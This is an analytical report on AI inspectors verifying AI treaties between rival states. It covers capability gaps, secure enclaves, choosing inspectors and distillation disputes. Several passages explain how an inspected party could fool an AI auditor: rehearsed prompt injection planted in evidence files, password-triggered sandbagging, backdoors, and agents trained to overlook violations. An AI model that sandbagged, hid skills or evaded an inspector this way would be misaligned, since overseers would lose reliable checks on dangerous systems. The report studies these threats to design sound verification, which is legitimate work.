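# The Capability Gap Between an AI Inspector and the Frontier Systems It Audits

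## What an AI inspector does and how a capability gap is measured

An AI inspector is an AI model used by parties that distrust each other. It examines a party's AI systems or records and reports to them on that party's compliance. It can protect confidential information better than a human inspector, who would remember a rival's source code after reading it, because the two sides can wipe the model's memory after each job and limit its output to a few words. However, a model that both sides trust may be older or smaller than the systems it examines, and a clean report from a much weaker model may mean only that it missed something. The difference in ability between the inspector and the system it inspects is called the capability gap.

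### Two states and one inspector

Suppose two rival states, A and B, both have companies that train frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence. The states agree on a capability limit under which no new model may have a better than even chance of breaking into a defended test network, without human help, in a hundred attempts. Before a developer in either state deploys a new model, a copy of a shared model that both states have vetted runs for a week on a sealed machine in the developer's data centre. The shared model studies the new one and outputs either "within the limit" or "over the limit", and nothing else leaves the machine.

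When the new model belongs to B, B's developer is the inspected party and A's government is the relying party, which has to act on the verdict. The roles swap when A has a new model. A cannot check the verdict against the evidence, because the arrangement is meant to keep that evidence from A. A most needs the inspector to have high sensitivity, which is the share of real violations it flags, while a dishonest developer in B hopes it will miss a violation. An honest developer worries more about the false-alarm rate, which is the share of compliant systems wrongly flagged, because one false alarm could block a lawful model or start a diplomatic crisis.

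The case is invented, and the United States and China are a long way from it. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). President Trump then announced "joint guardrails" with President Xi but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor a separate understanding on military AI (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

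### What there is to inspect

B's new model consists of weights, the many billions of numbers that training adjusted. When someone types in a question, the computer combines it with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. The intermediate results are the model's activations and, unlike the weights, they change with every input. The model's training record consists of the code, data and settings that produced the model, the logs, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saved partway through training.

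How much of this the inspector sees depends on negotiation. With black-box access, it can only send inputs to B's model and read the outputs. White-box access also lets it examine the weights and activations and, if the terms allow, fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the inspector chooses.

The agreement limits what B's model *can* do, and a model's first answers seldom show its full ability. A system that fails to break into the test network when given a one-line request may succeed with a detailed prompt, a set of hacking tools and some extra training. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. It is hard even when the developer cooperates, and harder if the model is sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability on a test, whether because its developer trained it to or for some other reason.

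### A model as the trusted third party

Two parties with secrets have traditionally chosen between a human intermediary and cryptography. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) proposed another option, in which a capable machine learning model replaces the human intermediary. They write about private computation in general and do not discuss arms control, but the same structure applies there too.

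Shumailov and colleagues start from an old problem in cryptography. Several parties hold private data x₁, …, xₙ and want to compute an agreed function, y = F(x₁, …, xₙ), correctly and without learning anything else about each other's data. In the textbook version, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. Cryptographers can solve this because they can write F as a circuit, a fixed arrangement of logical operations. Nobody can write a circuit for "does this model exceed the cyber limit?", so their proposal replaces the circuit with a model. The parties agree in advance on the model, its prompt, the inputs it may receive and the outputs it may give. In the case of A and B, the private input is B's new system with its records, and the permitted outputs are the two phrases.

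Shumailov and colleagues attach three conditions to the proposal. The model must be stateless, so that it retains nothing from the data it handles. The flow of information in and out must be explicit and fixed, and the parties must be able to verify that the right model, prompt and constraints are in use. The model must also be trustworthy and capable of the task. In 2025 they judged all of these "currently only partially achievable". Statelessness and information flow are engineering problems, and the rest of this report assumes they are solved, so that the inspector runs unaltered and releases only its verdict. The remaining question is whether the model is capable, which the proposal defines loosely. The model must compute F with a degree of accuracy and efficiency that its users find acceptable. States A and B would therefore have to decide how many misses and false alarms they could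 tolerate. They also couldn't prove an answer right, because a question in ordinary language has no exact mathematical counterpart to check it against.

In the closest worked example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores passwords unencrypted, and the business wants to keep its code private. They agree on a model and a prompt, and the model reads the code and the database and outputs only YES or NO. This resembles a small version of the inspection in B's data centre, but it is easier because a password database is not more capable than the model reading it and does not behave differently when tested.

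Shumailov and colleagues also ran a small experiment on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model from 2024. They gave it a proposed colouring for each of a thousand randomly generated graphs (networks of 5 to 25 points joined by lines). The model had to answer YES if no two joined points shared a colour and NO otherwise. It was right 35% of the time. Its YES answers were correct 83% of the time, but it answered YES to only 14% of the valid colourings.

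If an invalid colouring counts as a violation, those figures give the model a false-alarm rate of 86% as an inspector. If all three figures describe the same set of graphs, they also imply a sensitivity of about 92%. At those rates, the model was answering NO to nearly everything and barely distinguishing bad colourings from good ones. The model is long outdated and its score is no guide to current systems, but for any inspector, a sensitivity figure is close to meaningless without the false-alarm rate.

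### Secure execution and the choice of inspector

The arrangement works only if A knows that the machine in B's data centre is running the agreed inspector and not a copy altered to favour B. The usual solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected area in a processor. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes three properties of such an environment. Isolation prevents outside software from reading or altering what runs inside, the memory is encrypted and protected against tampering, and remote attestation lets the chip prove to a remote party which program it is running. For attestation, A sends the chip a new random number. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the program, signs the fingerprint and the number together with a secret key held in the hardware, and sends back the signature. A checks the signature against the agreed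 inspector's fingerprint and the number it sent, so an old reply cannot be reused.

All of this depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer. Duddu and He state this as an assumption, but a state might well not trust a rival's industry. The purely cryptographic alternative doesn't require that trust, but they put its reported running time at hundreds of seconds for each token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at one step. That is too slow for an inspector to get through a training record.

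They present their system as the first design and implementation of the idea, and say that Shumailov and colleagues gave no concrete details for building one. Their demonstrations include answering questions about a confidential document, finding categories that several private collections share, and searching a private database, but none has one model examine another.

Secure execution also narrows the choice of inspector. Full attestation requires the parties to see what they are attesting, which, as Shumailov and colleagues point out, restricts them in practice to open models, whose weights are known. State A could not use its best secret model as the inspector without revealing its weights. Anyone can also search a copy of an open model for inputs that fool it, so B's developer could rehearse the inspection repeatedly beforehand.

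### Four ways to fall short

Suppose B's model is over the limit and the inspector reports that it is within the limit. The inspector may have lacked general ability, ability in one domain, information, or time and computing power. All of these lead to the same wrong verdict, but negotiators who treat them all as "the inspector is too weak" are likely to choose the wrong remedy.

An inspector that lacks general ability can fail even when it has access to all the evidence. B's engineers have hidden hacking data behind a series of dull steps. One script renames a file, another merges it with ten others, and a training run three weeks later picks up the result under a new name. The inspector has every file and plenty of time, but it fails to follow the data through these steps. The remedy is to use a more able model or to divide the work into pieces small enough for this one. Researchers have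 tested the second approach in experiments with weak judges.

An inspector can also reason as well as B's model about most things but know little about attacking networks. The states may have deliberately removed this knowledge so that the inspector could not be used as a weapon. B's model could then write a working attack that the inspector mistakes for maintenance code. A more able inspector that lacked the same knowledge could easily make the same mistake. A domain-specific tool would help, such as a test network that registers break-ins automatically, so that the inspector need not recognise them. The colouring experiment includes a mild version of this remedy. Shumailov and colleagues found that models that were bad at judging colourings themselves succeeded more often at writing a correct program to check them.

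Now suppose the inspector has every ability that B's model has, but only black-box access. B has trained its model to fail at hacking unless a long random password appears in the prompt. The model fails every test, so the inspector reasonably reports that it cannot hack. More intelligence would not help the inspector guess the password. Because it lacks information, it needs access either to the training data that contains the password or to the weights, which would let it try to bring out the hidden skill through further training.

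Time and computing power are the easiest of the four to quantify. Suppose B's model breaks into the test network in 2% of independent attempts. Over a hundred attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, well over the agreed limit of 50%. An inspector with time for ten attempts has only an 18% chance of seeing a success. The 50% limit over a hundred attempts corresponds to a success rate of roughly 0.7% per attempt, and the inspector would need to see about 430 failures in a row to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. A smarter inspector that also stopped at ten attempts would have the same problem unless it had some other kind of evidence, so this inspector needs more time or more computing power.

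The benefit of each remedy depends on what else the inspector lacks. A complete training record may let a less capable inspector find in an hour what a far more capable one with black-box access would never find, but it gives an inspector already short of time much more to read. The states can find out which shortage they have by testing the inspector on models whose abilities they already know and changing one factor at a time. For example, if the inspector has the incriminating file and still gets the answer wrong, lack of access did not cause the error.

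### Yardsticks for the gap

The most common measure of the gap is the number of months since the best model in the world first matched the inspector's present ability. This is easy to understand, and it suits a treaty, which has to set dates for replacing the inspector. But the amount of progress in a month can change. If progress at the frontier doubles in speed, an inspector that stays six months behind will be twice as far behind in ability. A lag counted from public releases will also tend to be too short, because outsiders can date only the models they know about, and B is assumed not to have released the system in its data centre.

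The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, measures ability directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score per model. The statistical idea underneath is that a model's expected result on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's ability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

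Here *a* is how sharply results on that benchmark rise with ability. When C equals D, the expected result is one half. Epoch AI estimates abilities and difficulties together, so it can place two models on the same scale even if they haven't taken all the same tests. Dividing a gap in points by the frontier's monthly gain converts it to months. If the frontier gains one point a month, a six-point gap is six months.

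A single score doesn't show a model's individual strengths and weaknesses. An inspector that knows nothing about network attacks could score the same as B's model on the index and still be useless for answering the agreement's one question. The benchmarks also test whether a model can do tasks, which is a somewhat different skill from catching another model that hides what it can do. Finally, the index doesn't correct for sandbagging. If B's model sandbags, its score drops and the gap looks smaller than it is, which is a worse error than overestimating the gap.

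Elo ratings, which come from chess, measure players' relative strength. If one player is rated d points above another, its expected share of wins, ignoring draws, is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. Inspection can be treated as a game in which one model conceals a forbidden skill and the other has to find it. An inspector rated 200 points below the systems it faces would catch about one in four.

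Of the three, this is the closest to the inspector's real work and also the most fragile. The rating applies only to the game as played, under its rules on access and time, so a rating earned with white-box access is little evidence of how the same inspector would perform with only black-box access. A win rate alone can also mislead, because an inspector that always answers "over the limit" never loses a game of hide and seek in which every model is over the limit. The designers therefore have to include models within the limit and count false accusations as losses.

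No measure of this kind gives A and B the inspector's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, which they need. To measure these, the states have to run the inspector on models whose true abilities they have already established. Those models are bound to be older than the ones the agreement covers, so even a careful trial can't directly show how well the inspector performs on the newer models.

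## Whether an inspector both sides trust must lag the frontier

A and B would have no gap to measure if the best model in existence could serve as their inspector. There is a short argument that it cannot:

1. Each state will rely only on an inspector it can examine.
2. Examining a model requires its weights.
3. No developer will give a rival the weights of its best model.
4. So any inspector that A and B share is weaker than the best model.

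The first three lines describe how states and companies behave, so each could fail in a particular case. The conclusion also compares the inspector only with the best model anywhere, and the system under inspection may be well short of that. If A has the best model, B's developers trail it by a year, and the shared inspector trails it by six months, the inspector is weaker than the systems it examines in A but stronger than those in B.

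### Why reading the weights may not be enough

B could accept an inspector without seeing its weights, but its examination of the model would be poor. B could use remote attestation against the fingerprint of A's secret model to confirm that the inspector had never changed, but not to learn what A had trained it to do. Black-box tests would not reliably reveal that either, because they can miss a behaviour that depends on a secret password. With the weights, B could study the model in its own facilities for months and retrain it to bring out anything hidden.

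Even a thorough examination may not satisfy a rival state. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats foreign software as untrusted even after inspection unless someone can formally verify it, that is, prove mathematically that it meets its specification. Nobody can write an exact specification for "notices hidden hacking ability", so no large language model would pass. The paper also lists detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger, as an open research question. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, would still worry state B if a company in state A had made it.

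Cankaya's rule exempts software that the relying state made itself. State A doesn't have to examine its own model before relying on it, because it knows how it trained the model. The first line of the argument is therefore too strong. A safer claim is that a state won't rely on a *rival's* model without examining it, and perhaps not even then.

Even when the weights are public, a more capable model can be less trusted. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered using AI systems to review sensitive data and release only a harmless result. They rated the idea as moderately feasible, needing another one to four years of development, and said models would have to better resist jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its rules. They also warned that a model capable enough for a given task might not be trustworthy.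 If they are right, A and B might choose an older open-weight model whose behaviour they understand better over the strongest one available.

### A prototype with a weak mode and a strong one

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built a system that directly involves this choice. One program asks questions on behalf of the party that wants assurance, and another supplies the private files of the party under audit. The auditor between them is a language model with search tools, running inside a trusted execution environment. It reads whatever files it needs and can answer only true, false, unsure or error. In the running example, A would ask the questions and B would own the files.

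The auditor has two modes. In local mode, a small open-weight model runs entirely inside the protected environment, and nothing it reads leaves. In remote mode, the auditor sends what it reads to a commercial frontier model such as Gemini 3 or GPT-5.1. This hides the files from the questioner but not from the company that runs the model. Rowstron calls this a significant compromise and accepts it because frontier models give better results. The problem would be worse between rival states, because if the provider were based in A, B would be sending its source code to a company in the country it wanted to keep the code from.

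All of Rowstron's results, including the figures below, come from remote mode, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview doing the reasoning. His processor lacked the necessary security feature, so he emulated the protected environment. A and B would probably refuse remote mode, and he reports no results for the mode they might accept.

Rowstron took 21 computer science papers with public code and treated the code as private. For each paper, he asked whether the code implemented what the paper described and whether there was good evidence that the published results came from it. He also asked whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes.

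On the two questions that compare the code with the paper, the auditor answered yes 37 times out of 42. Rowstron checked the five exceptions by hand and thought the auditor was probably right. He then repeated the audits with a randomly chosen wrong paper each time, and all 42 answers were no. If a mismatch between paper and code counts as a violation, the auditor caught all 21. With so few trials, the miss rate could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. More importantly, these mismatches were about as obvious as they could be, and nobody had designed the code to deceive the auditor. In a subtler case, an early draft of Rowstron's own paper described limits on the number of questions that he had not yet programmed, and the auditor reported them missing.

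The other three questions concern only the code, which was the same in both rounds, so the answers should not have changed. But 18 of the 63 (29%) did. (Rowstron's figure of less than 20% holds only if the total includes the 42 answers about the paper.) On cryptography, 8 of 21 answers changed, five of them between yes and no. If each question has one right answer, at least one answer in every changed pair is wrong, so at least 18 of the 126 answers across the two rounds (14%) were wrong. Rowstron thinks the changes fell mostly on borderline cases, which is plausible, but those are also the cases two states would argue about.

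As a further check, Rowstron gave the files, questions and verdicts to Gemini CLI, a coding tool. It agreed with every answer about whether the code matched the paper and disputed 11 of the other 63, in a few cases only over the reasons. In one dispute, the auditor had judged a codebase complete, but Gemini CLI found that its source files were empty skeletons. This is weak evidence about the true error rate, because Gemini CLI used the same model as the auditor and could see the auditor's verdicts. Rowstron did not check every statement by hand.

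### What openness costs

Suppose A and B agree on an open-weight inspector. Each side can test the inspector privately for as long as it likes, which also lets B rehearse the inspection.

The simplest attack is prompt injection, in which B plants instructions inside a file that the inspector will read as evidence. Rowstron says an auditor that has to read raw files can't avoid such text without doing its job less well. His defence requires B to commit to a fingerprint of every file before the audit begins, and both programs to sign a running log of everything they exchange. B then can't change a file halfway through or, if the injection is discovered later, deny having supplied the text. However, the detailed audit report is encrypted so that only B can open it. Rowstron expects the law or a contract to force its release when someone suspects cheating, but A has no court that could compel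 B.

Having to fix the files in advance also does little to hinder a developer that has rehearsed. Suppose one planted instruction in a hundred works. Against a model it has never seen, B gets one try, with a 99% chance of failing and perhaps being caught. If B has its own copy of the model, it can test 300 instructions beforehand, with a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and use only that one in the inspection. Cankaya makes the same point about verification equipment in general, which an attacker can replicate and practise on in secret. He also writes that cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. Rehearsal lowers the chance of detection, and raising the penalty doesn't help much once that chance is close to zero.

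A and B can make rehearsal harder. They could certify several open-weight models and choose one at random on the day, so that B would need text that fools all of them. A could also hold back its exact questions, as Rowstron's questioner does by choosing each question based on the last answer. These measures make cheating harder, but a closed model of equal ability would still be harder to fool. An open-weight inspector is therefore handicapped both by its lower ability and by B's chance to rehearse against it, and a comparison of benchmark scores reflects only the lower ability.

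### A closed model that only one side trusts

If the inspector is A's own secret model, A knows that nobody has trained it to overlook violations. B still needs protection against leaks and false accusations, but the arrangement around the model may provide enough.

Restricting the inspector's outputs provides most of the protection for B's files. A choice between two phrases carries at most one bit of information, whatever the model has learned about them. Rowstron's system is looser, with four possible answers and a budget of around 40 questions, but it can release at most about 80 bits in a session. That is far too little to copy a codebase, though a hostile questioner could learn a few dozen well-chosen facts.

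A could still abuse the verdict, for example by training its model to answer "over the limit" whenever B's code uses a particular new training method. A would learn one valuable fact, and B would look guilty. To protect itself, B could appeal and have a model it trusts re-examine the evidence in the same sealed room, along with anything B wants to add. An honest developer usually has some evidence that clears it, and repeated failed accusations would count against A. B might well accept an occasional false accusation if the alternative was no agreement.

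Deciding where to put the machine is harder. A's weights and B's evidence have to be in the same place, so one of them has to be moved to the other. Although A no longer has to disclose its best model's weights, an inspection in B's data centre would require A to guard them in a building where its rival controls the doors, power supply and staff.

### Joint custody of a frontier model

Researchers have tried shared control over secret weights on a small scale. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by OpenMined, which builds privacy tools, with the UK AI Safety Institute and the developer Anthropic. They placed a model and a set of biology questions in one secure enclave, which produced certificates showing that it ran only code both sides had approved. The setup was meant to hide the weights from the institute and the questions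 from Anthropic, and the evaluation took under two hours.

In a treaty inspection, the secret model would do the examining rather than be examined, but the security measures would be the same. The trial shows that two organisations can agree on the code and run it. It provides little evidence about security, because the questions and the model, a small one from 2019 called GPT-2, were both public. The British agency and American company involved also have much less reason to attack each other's hardware than A and B do.

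Proposals for rival states rely more on physical security than on secure chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure among the things still to be built. Cankaya doubts that either state would trust commercial secure chips. In his design, each side brings its own computers into an isolated room, possibly no more than three server racks, and both sides watch the cables and the people. Three racks are much easier to guard than a data centre, but a security failure would be severe because B needs to copy A's weights only once. A missed violation is less serious, since the inspector may catch the next one. A would therefore probably send a model a little behind its best, and the inspector would again lag the frontier, this time by A's choice.

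### Several inspectors instead of one

A and B could also pool closed models from, say, five countries and release a verdict only if three agree. No single state could then pass a hidden message or force a false accusation through, because it would need two others to collude with it.

Voting also changes what the pool can detect. Suppose each model catches 70% of violations, wrongly flags 10% of compliant systems, and makes its mistakes independently of the others. A majority vote of five models catches 84% of violations and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of compliant systems. But if B hides the violation well enough that each model catches only 40%, the majority catches 32%, fewer than any single model would. If one flag were enough, the pool would catch 92% of these well-hidden violations, but it would also wrongly flag 41% of compliant systems and let any one country accuse B whenever it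 liked. In practice the mistakes would not be independent, because developers train their models on much of the same text and an injection that works on one model may well work on others.

A pool of five models still lags the frontier unless at least three of them are frontier models. If only two countries have frontier models, the other three models in the pool can outvote those countries' models on the violations that only a frontier model would notice.

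Cankaya suggests a different arrangement, with separate evaluators for A, B and a third party. All three receive the same evidence, and a result is released only if they agree. If they disagree, an investigation begins. A could use its own best model as its evaluator without asking B to trust it. Cankaya leaves the choice of inspection software open, but mentions a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which Claude, a closed model made by Anthropic, judged from power and memory readings whether a machine was training a model or running one.

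Requiring the evaluators to agree is reasonable when they repeat a calculation, because the right answer is exact, but agreement is harder to reach on questions of judgement. Three independent inspectors that are each right 90% of the time would agree in only 73% of cases, so about one inspection in four would end in an investigation. Even a single inspector can be inconsistent. Rowstron's auditor didn't reliably give the same answer each time to questions such as whether the cryptography was sound. Disagreement also creates a security risk, because a device can leak one bit by failing on purpose. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate, but frequent honest disagreement would quickly use up that allowance.

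If each state used its own inspector, at least neither would depend on a shared model. State A's inspector would then lag state B's system only if A's whole industry did. The leading state could inspect with a model more capable than the system it was auditing, while the trailing state would have to choose between its own weaker model and a shared one.

### Human inspectors inside the laboratories

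The most direct way around the argument is to do without an AI inspector. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, in which the United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, and they could question employees. The proposal's main claim is that this would make it extremely hard for a company to hide an unapproved training run.

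The inspectors would have far too much to read, so the article suggests that they direct the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside models, to search the records for possible violations. The company's agents may well be frontier models, which would close the gap, but the company could have trained them to overlook certain things. Inspectors can check what an agent flags more easily than what it leaves out. They could add known violations to a copy of the logs and count how many the agent reports, although an agent trained to ignore one project might still pass. Using outside models brings back the original problem of finding a strong model that both sides trust.

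Whole-Lab Inspection also gives up the confidentiality that an AI inspector is meant to protect. The article accepts this but argues that little would be lost, because AI companies already leak. Staff move between them, spies can bribe or coerce employees, and hackers have many ways in. If so, the case for withholding weights is also weaker. But occasional leaks reveal less than letting a rival's staff read everything, and the access the article lists does not include the weights.

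The proposal is untested, and earlier work is more cautious about what visits can achieve. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) warns that a developer could hide code from inspectors or finish its work in an organisation that never registered as an AI developer. Baker and colleagues say that interviews and whistleblower programmes need relatively little preparation, but that their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how well they keep it. Human inspectors seem better suited to finding an illegal project than to judging whether an approved model can break into a defended network. Judging that requires testing, and inspectors would probably need AI help to test a strong enough model.

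### How large the lag would be

If A won't risk its best weights and B won't admit A's inspectors, the two states can only use open-weight models. The inspector's lag then depends on what developers publish. A company could close the gap in a day by releasing its best model, but the gap would grow every month if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing.

The inspector has to fit in the sealed machine, so the gap that matters to A and B can be wider than the one between the best open-weight model and the best closed one. Rowstron's example for local mode is a Llama model with eight billion parameters (weights), while Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has about fifty times as many. He expects chips with built-in protected environments to make room for much larger models, so this extra gap may be temporary.

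Later checks can make up for some of the lag. Cankaya separates collecting evidence from evaluating it. Devices in B's data centre record fingerprints of the network traffic, B keeps the underlying data, and A can demand a sample of it long afterwards. A stronger inspector could then re-examine this year's evidence next year, and B would have had no chance to rehearse against that inspector. The threat of a later check might deter a developer that has a lot to lose. But the check itself wouldn't stop B from deploying an illegal model in the meantime, so it suits limits on training better than limits meant to keep a dangerous system from ever being used.

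### Why the lag is likely but not necessary

The argument depends mostly on the claim that no developer will give a rival the weights of its best model. The two claims about trust and examination matter less, because A can rely on a model it built itself and B can protect itself through restricted outputs and appeals. But then either A has to place its weights where B might steal them, or B has to send its secrets to A. Every workaround that uses a frontier model as the inspector has some version of this problem.

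A developer withholds its weights because they are valuable and because it fears strengthening a rival. If a government came to fear an undetected violation more than theft, it could order the release of a frontier model, or two governments could pay to train an inspector together and both keep the weights. Both steps are possible, so an inspector could be at the frontier when the states choose it, but the frontier may move during vetting.

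For now, the inspector will probably lag the frontier. The states best able to supply a frontier inspector have the most to lose by sharing it, and Rowstron's choice of remote mode suggests that even without a hostile state, a designer who wants good results will choose a closed model. A and B should therefore plan for a shared inspector weaker than the best systems it examines, and treat the size of the gap as negotiable.

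## What the less advanced side gains from a shared inspector

Developers withhold their best weights partly because they fear strengthening a rival, and sharing an inspector could also strengthen one. From here on, we assume that A leads in AI and B trails. A capability transfer is any gain in what B can build or run that results from the inspection arrangement. B can gain by having the inspector's weights, whether A shared them or B stole them. B can also train its own models on the inspector's outputs, copy its tools and elicitation methods, or learn from its criteria which techniques A thinks are important.

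### Holding the weights

In a footnote about using a capable AI model to examine code and data, Baker and colleagues discuss how to protect the inspector's weights from theft. They treat this as one case of a wider problem, keeping the details of the verifier's tests private. Jointly secured clusters or trusted execution environments would solve both problems if they worked.

That answer works for an inspector that belongs to the relying state and that the other state never examines. It doesn't help when B insists on vetting the model in its own facilities, because B then has the weights and doesn't need to steal them. A has to assume that B will run the model, retrain it and use it for other purposes, so A's only safeguard is to choose a model that B gains little from having.

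How much B gains depends on what it already has. Let L be the ability of A's best model, W the ability of the best model B can already run, and I the ability of the inspector, all on one scale. If I is greater than W, B's best available model improves by I − W on the day the weights arrive. If I is no greater than W, B receives a model no better than one it already had. An inspector that transfers no general ability through its weights must therefore satisfy

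I ≤ W, and so L − I ≥ L − W.

The inspector has to trail A's best model by at least as much as B does. That minimum gap shrinks only if B catches up or A accepts some transfer.

Suppose B is four months behind A and the frontier gains 14 to 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the pace Epoch AI has measured since 2024. B's best model is then about 5 points below A's, and an inspector that transfers no capability to B must be at least that far below A's best too. The real gap may be larger. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique of a proposed US–China agreement, puts the American lead over China at perhaps eight months, or 9 to 10 points. If A handed over a model only one month behind its best, B would gain three months in the four-month case.

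This constraint weakens B's checks on A more than A's checks on B. An inspector at B's level is about as able as any model B can submit, but A's best models are 5 points above it. B therefore has two reasons to ask for a stronger inspector, to check A better and to have a better model, and A can't easily tell which matters more to B.

The comparison should use the day B receives the weights for vetting, which may be months before the first inspection. A also has to guess W from what B's developers have released. If B has kept a better model secret, A will choose a weaker inspector than it needs to.

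### Why the open-weight lag is only a proxy

An open-weight inspector meets the condition automatically, because B can download it with or without an agreement. Outsiders can also measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but that lag can differ from A's lead over B. B's best model may be one whose weights its developer hasn't published. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and its weights on 27 July, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). A count of open-weight models would have missed it for those eleven days. The best open-weight model may also come from A, and then its lag shows little about what B's developers can build. Unreleased models in A also distort the figure, as they distort any lag measured from public releases.

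A's lead over B can't exceed the true open-weight lag, because B can run any open-weight model, so W is at least as high as the best of them. If B has something better in private, A could offer a retired closed model that beats every open-weight one without giving B any general ability it lacks. But weights reveal a model's design, so B might still learn from the old model how to reach the same score with less computing power.

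### A weaker model with one stronger skill

An inspector can be useful even if it is less capable overall than B's best model. Suppose it scores 5 points lower overall, but A has trained it intensively to recognise network attacks. The inspector breaks into the agreed test network in 3% of attempts, and B's model in 0.5%. Over a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95% for the inspector and 39% for B's model. The agreed limit is 50%, so the inspector exceeds it and B's model does not, which raises a separate question about who may keep such an inspector.

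B could also have the inspector write thousands of worked attacks and train its own stronger model on them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to prompt for and how often.

The condition therefore has to hold separately in every field A wants to protect. It is hardest to meet in the field the agreement covers, because the inspector needs to be good there. A's lead in one field can also differ from its general lead. Anthropic has warned that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivals its own Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). This is a company's assessment of a competitor, but if it is right, A might have little left to protect in hacking even with a clear general lead.

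### Learning from the inspector's outputs

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes distillation as a cheap way to move skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student" with little loss of performance. Companies routinely distill their own models, but a competitor can also distill them without permission if it can collect enough of their answers.

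The less advanced side could not collect enough data from the inspector's verdicts to train a model by distillation. Ten thousand one-bit verdicts would yield about 1.25 kilobytes, or some 200 words of plain text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges in the campaigns it blamed on three Chinese companies. At 500 words each, that would be 8 billion words.

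If A keeps the weights secret but lets B question the inspector to test it, B can save the answers as training data. B can use detailed reports the same way, because each one it receives, as in Rowstron's system, is a sample of the inspector's reasoning. A could limit the number and length of these answers and reports, but a developer that believes the inspector has falsely accused it will want to know why.

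### The distillation disputes of 2026

American companies already accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models on a large scale. In February 2026, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American developers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). OpenAI also said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions, as The Deep View reported in *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*.

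Anthropic reported later that month that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and the use of software tools, and DeepSeek on reasoning and on finding acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with "high confidence" from internet addresses, account data, patterns of use and reports from unnamed partners.

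These counts come from the accuser and measure how often the companies queried Claude, not how much their models improved. The legal charge is also narrower than theft. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all judged such use a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual violation.

In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, made a more specific accusation in the dispute over Kimi K3. He said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). He also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between access routes to avoid detection (The Insider, *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*). Beijing had earlier called such complaints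 by American companies groundless.

Moonshot denied that it had distilled K3 from other models. Just Security quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher" because of the timing. Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) that other researchers saw no evidence for the distillation claim, and that some credited K3's technical innovations. However, The Insider cites an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers. That is consistent with distillation, but a model could also learn to do this from Claude's writing on the open web.

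OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry reported. The public evidence that Chinese companies queried American models in bulk is fairly detailed, but the evidence that K3 owes its ability to Fable 5 is much weaker.

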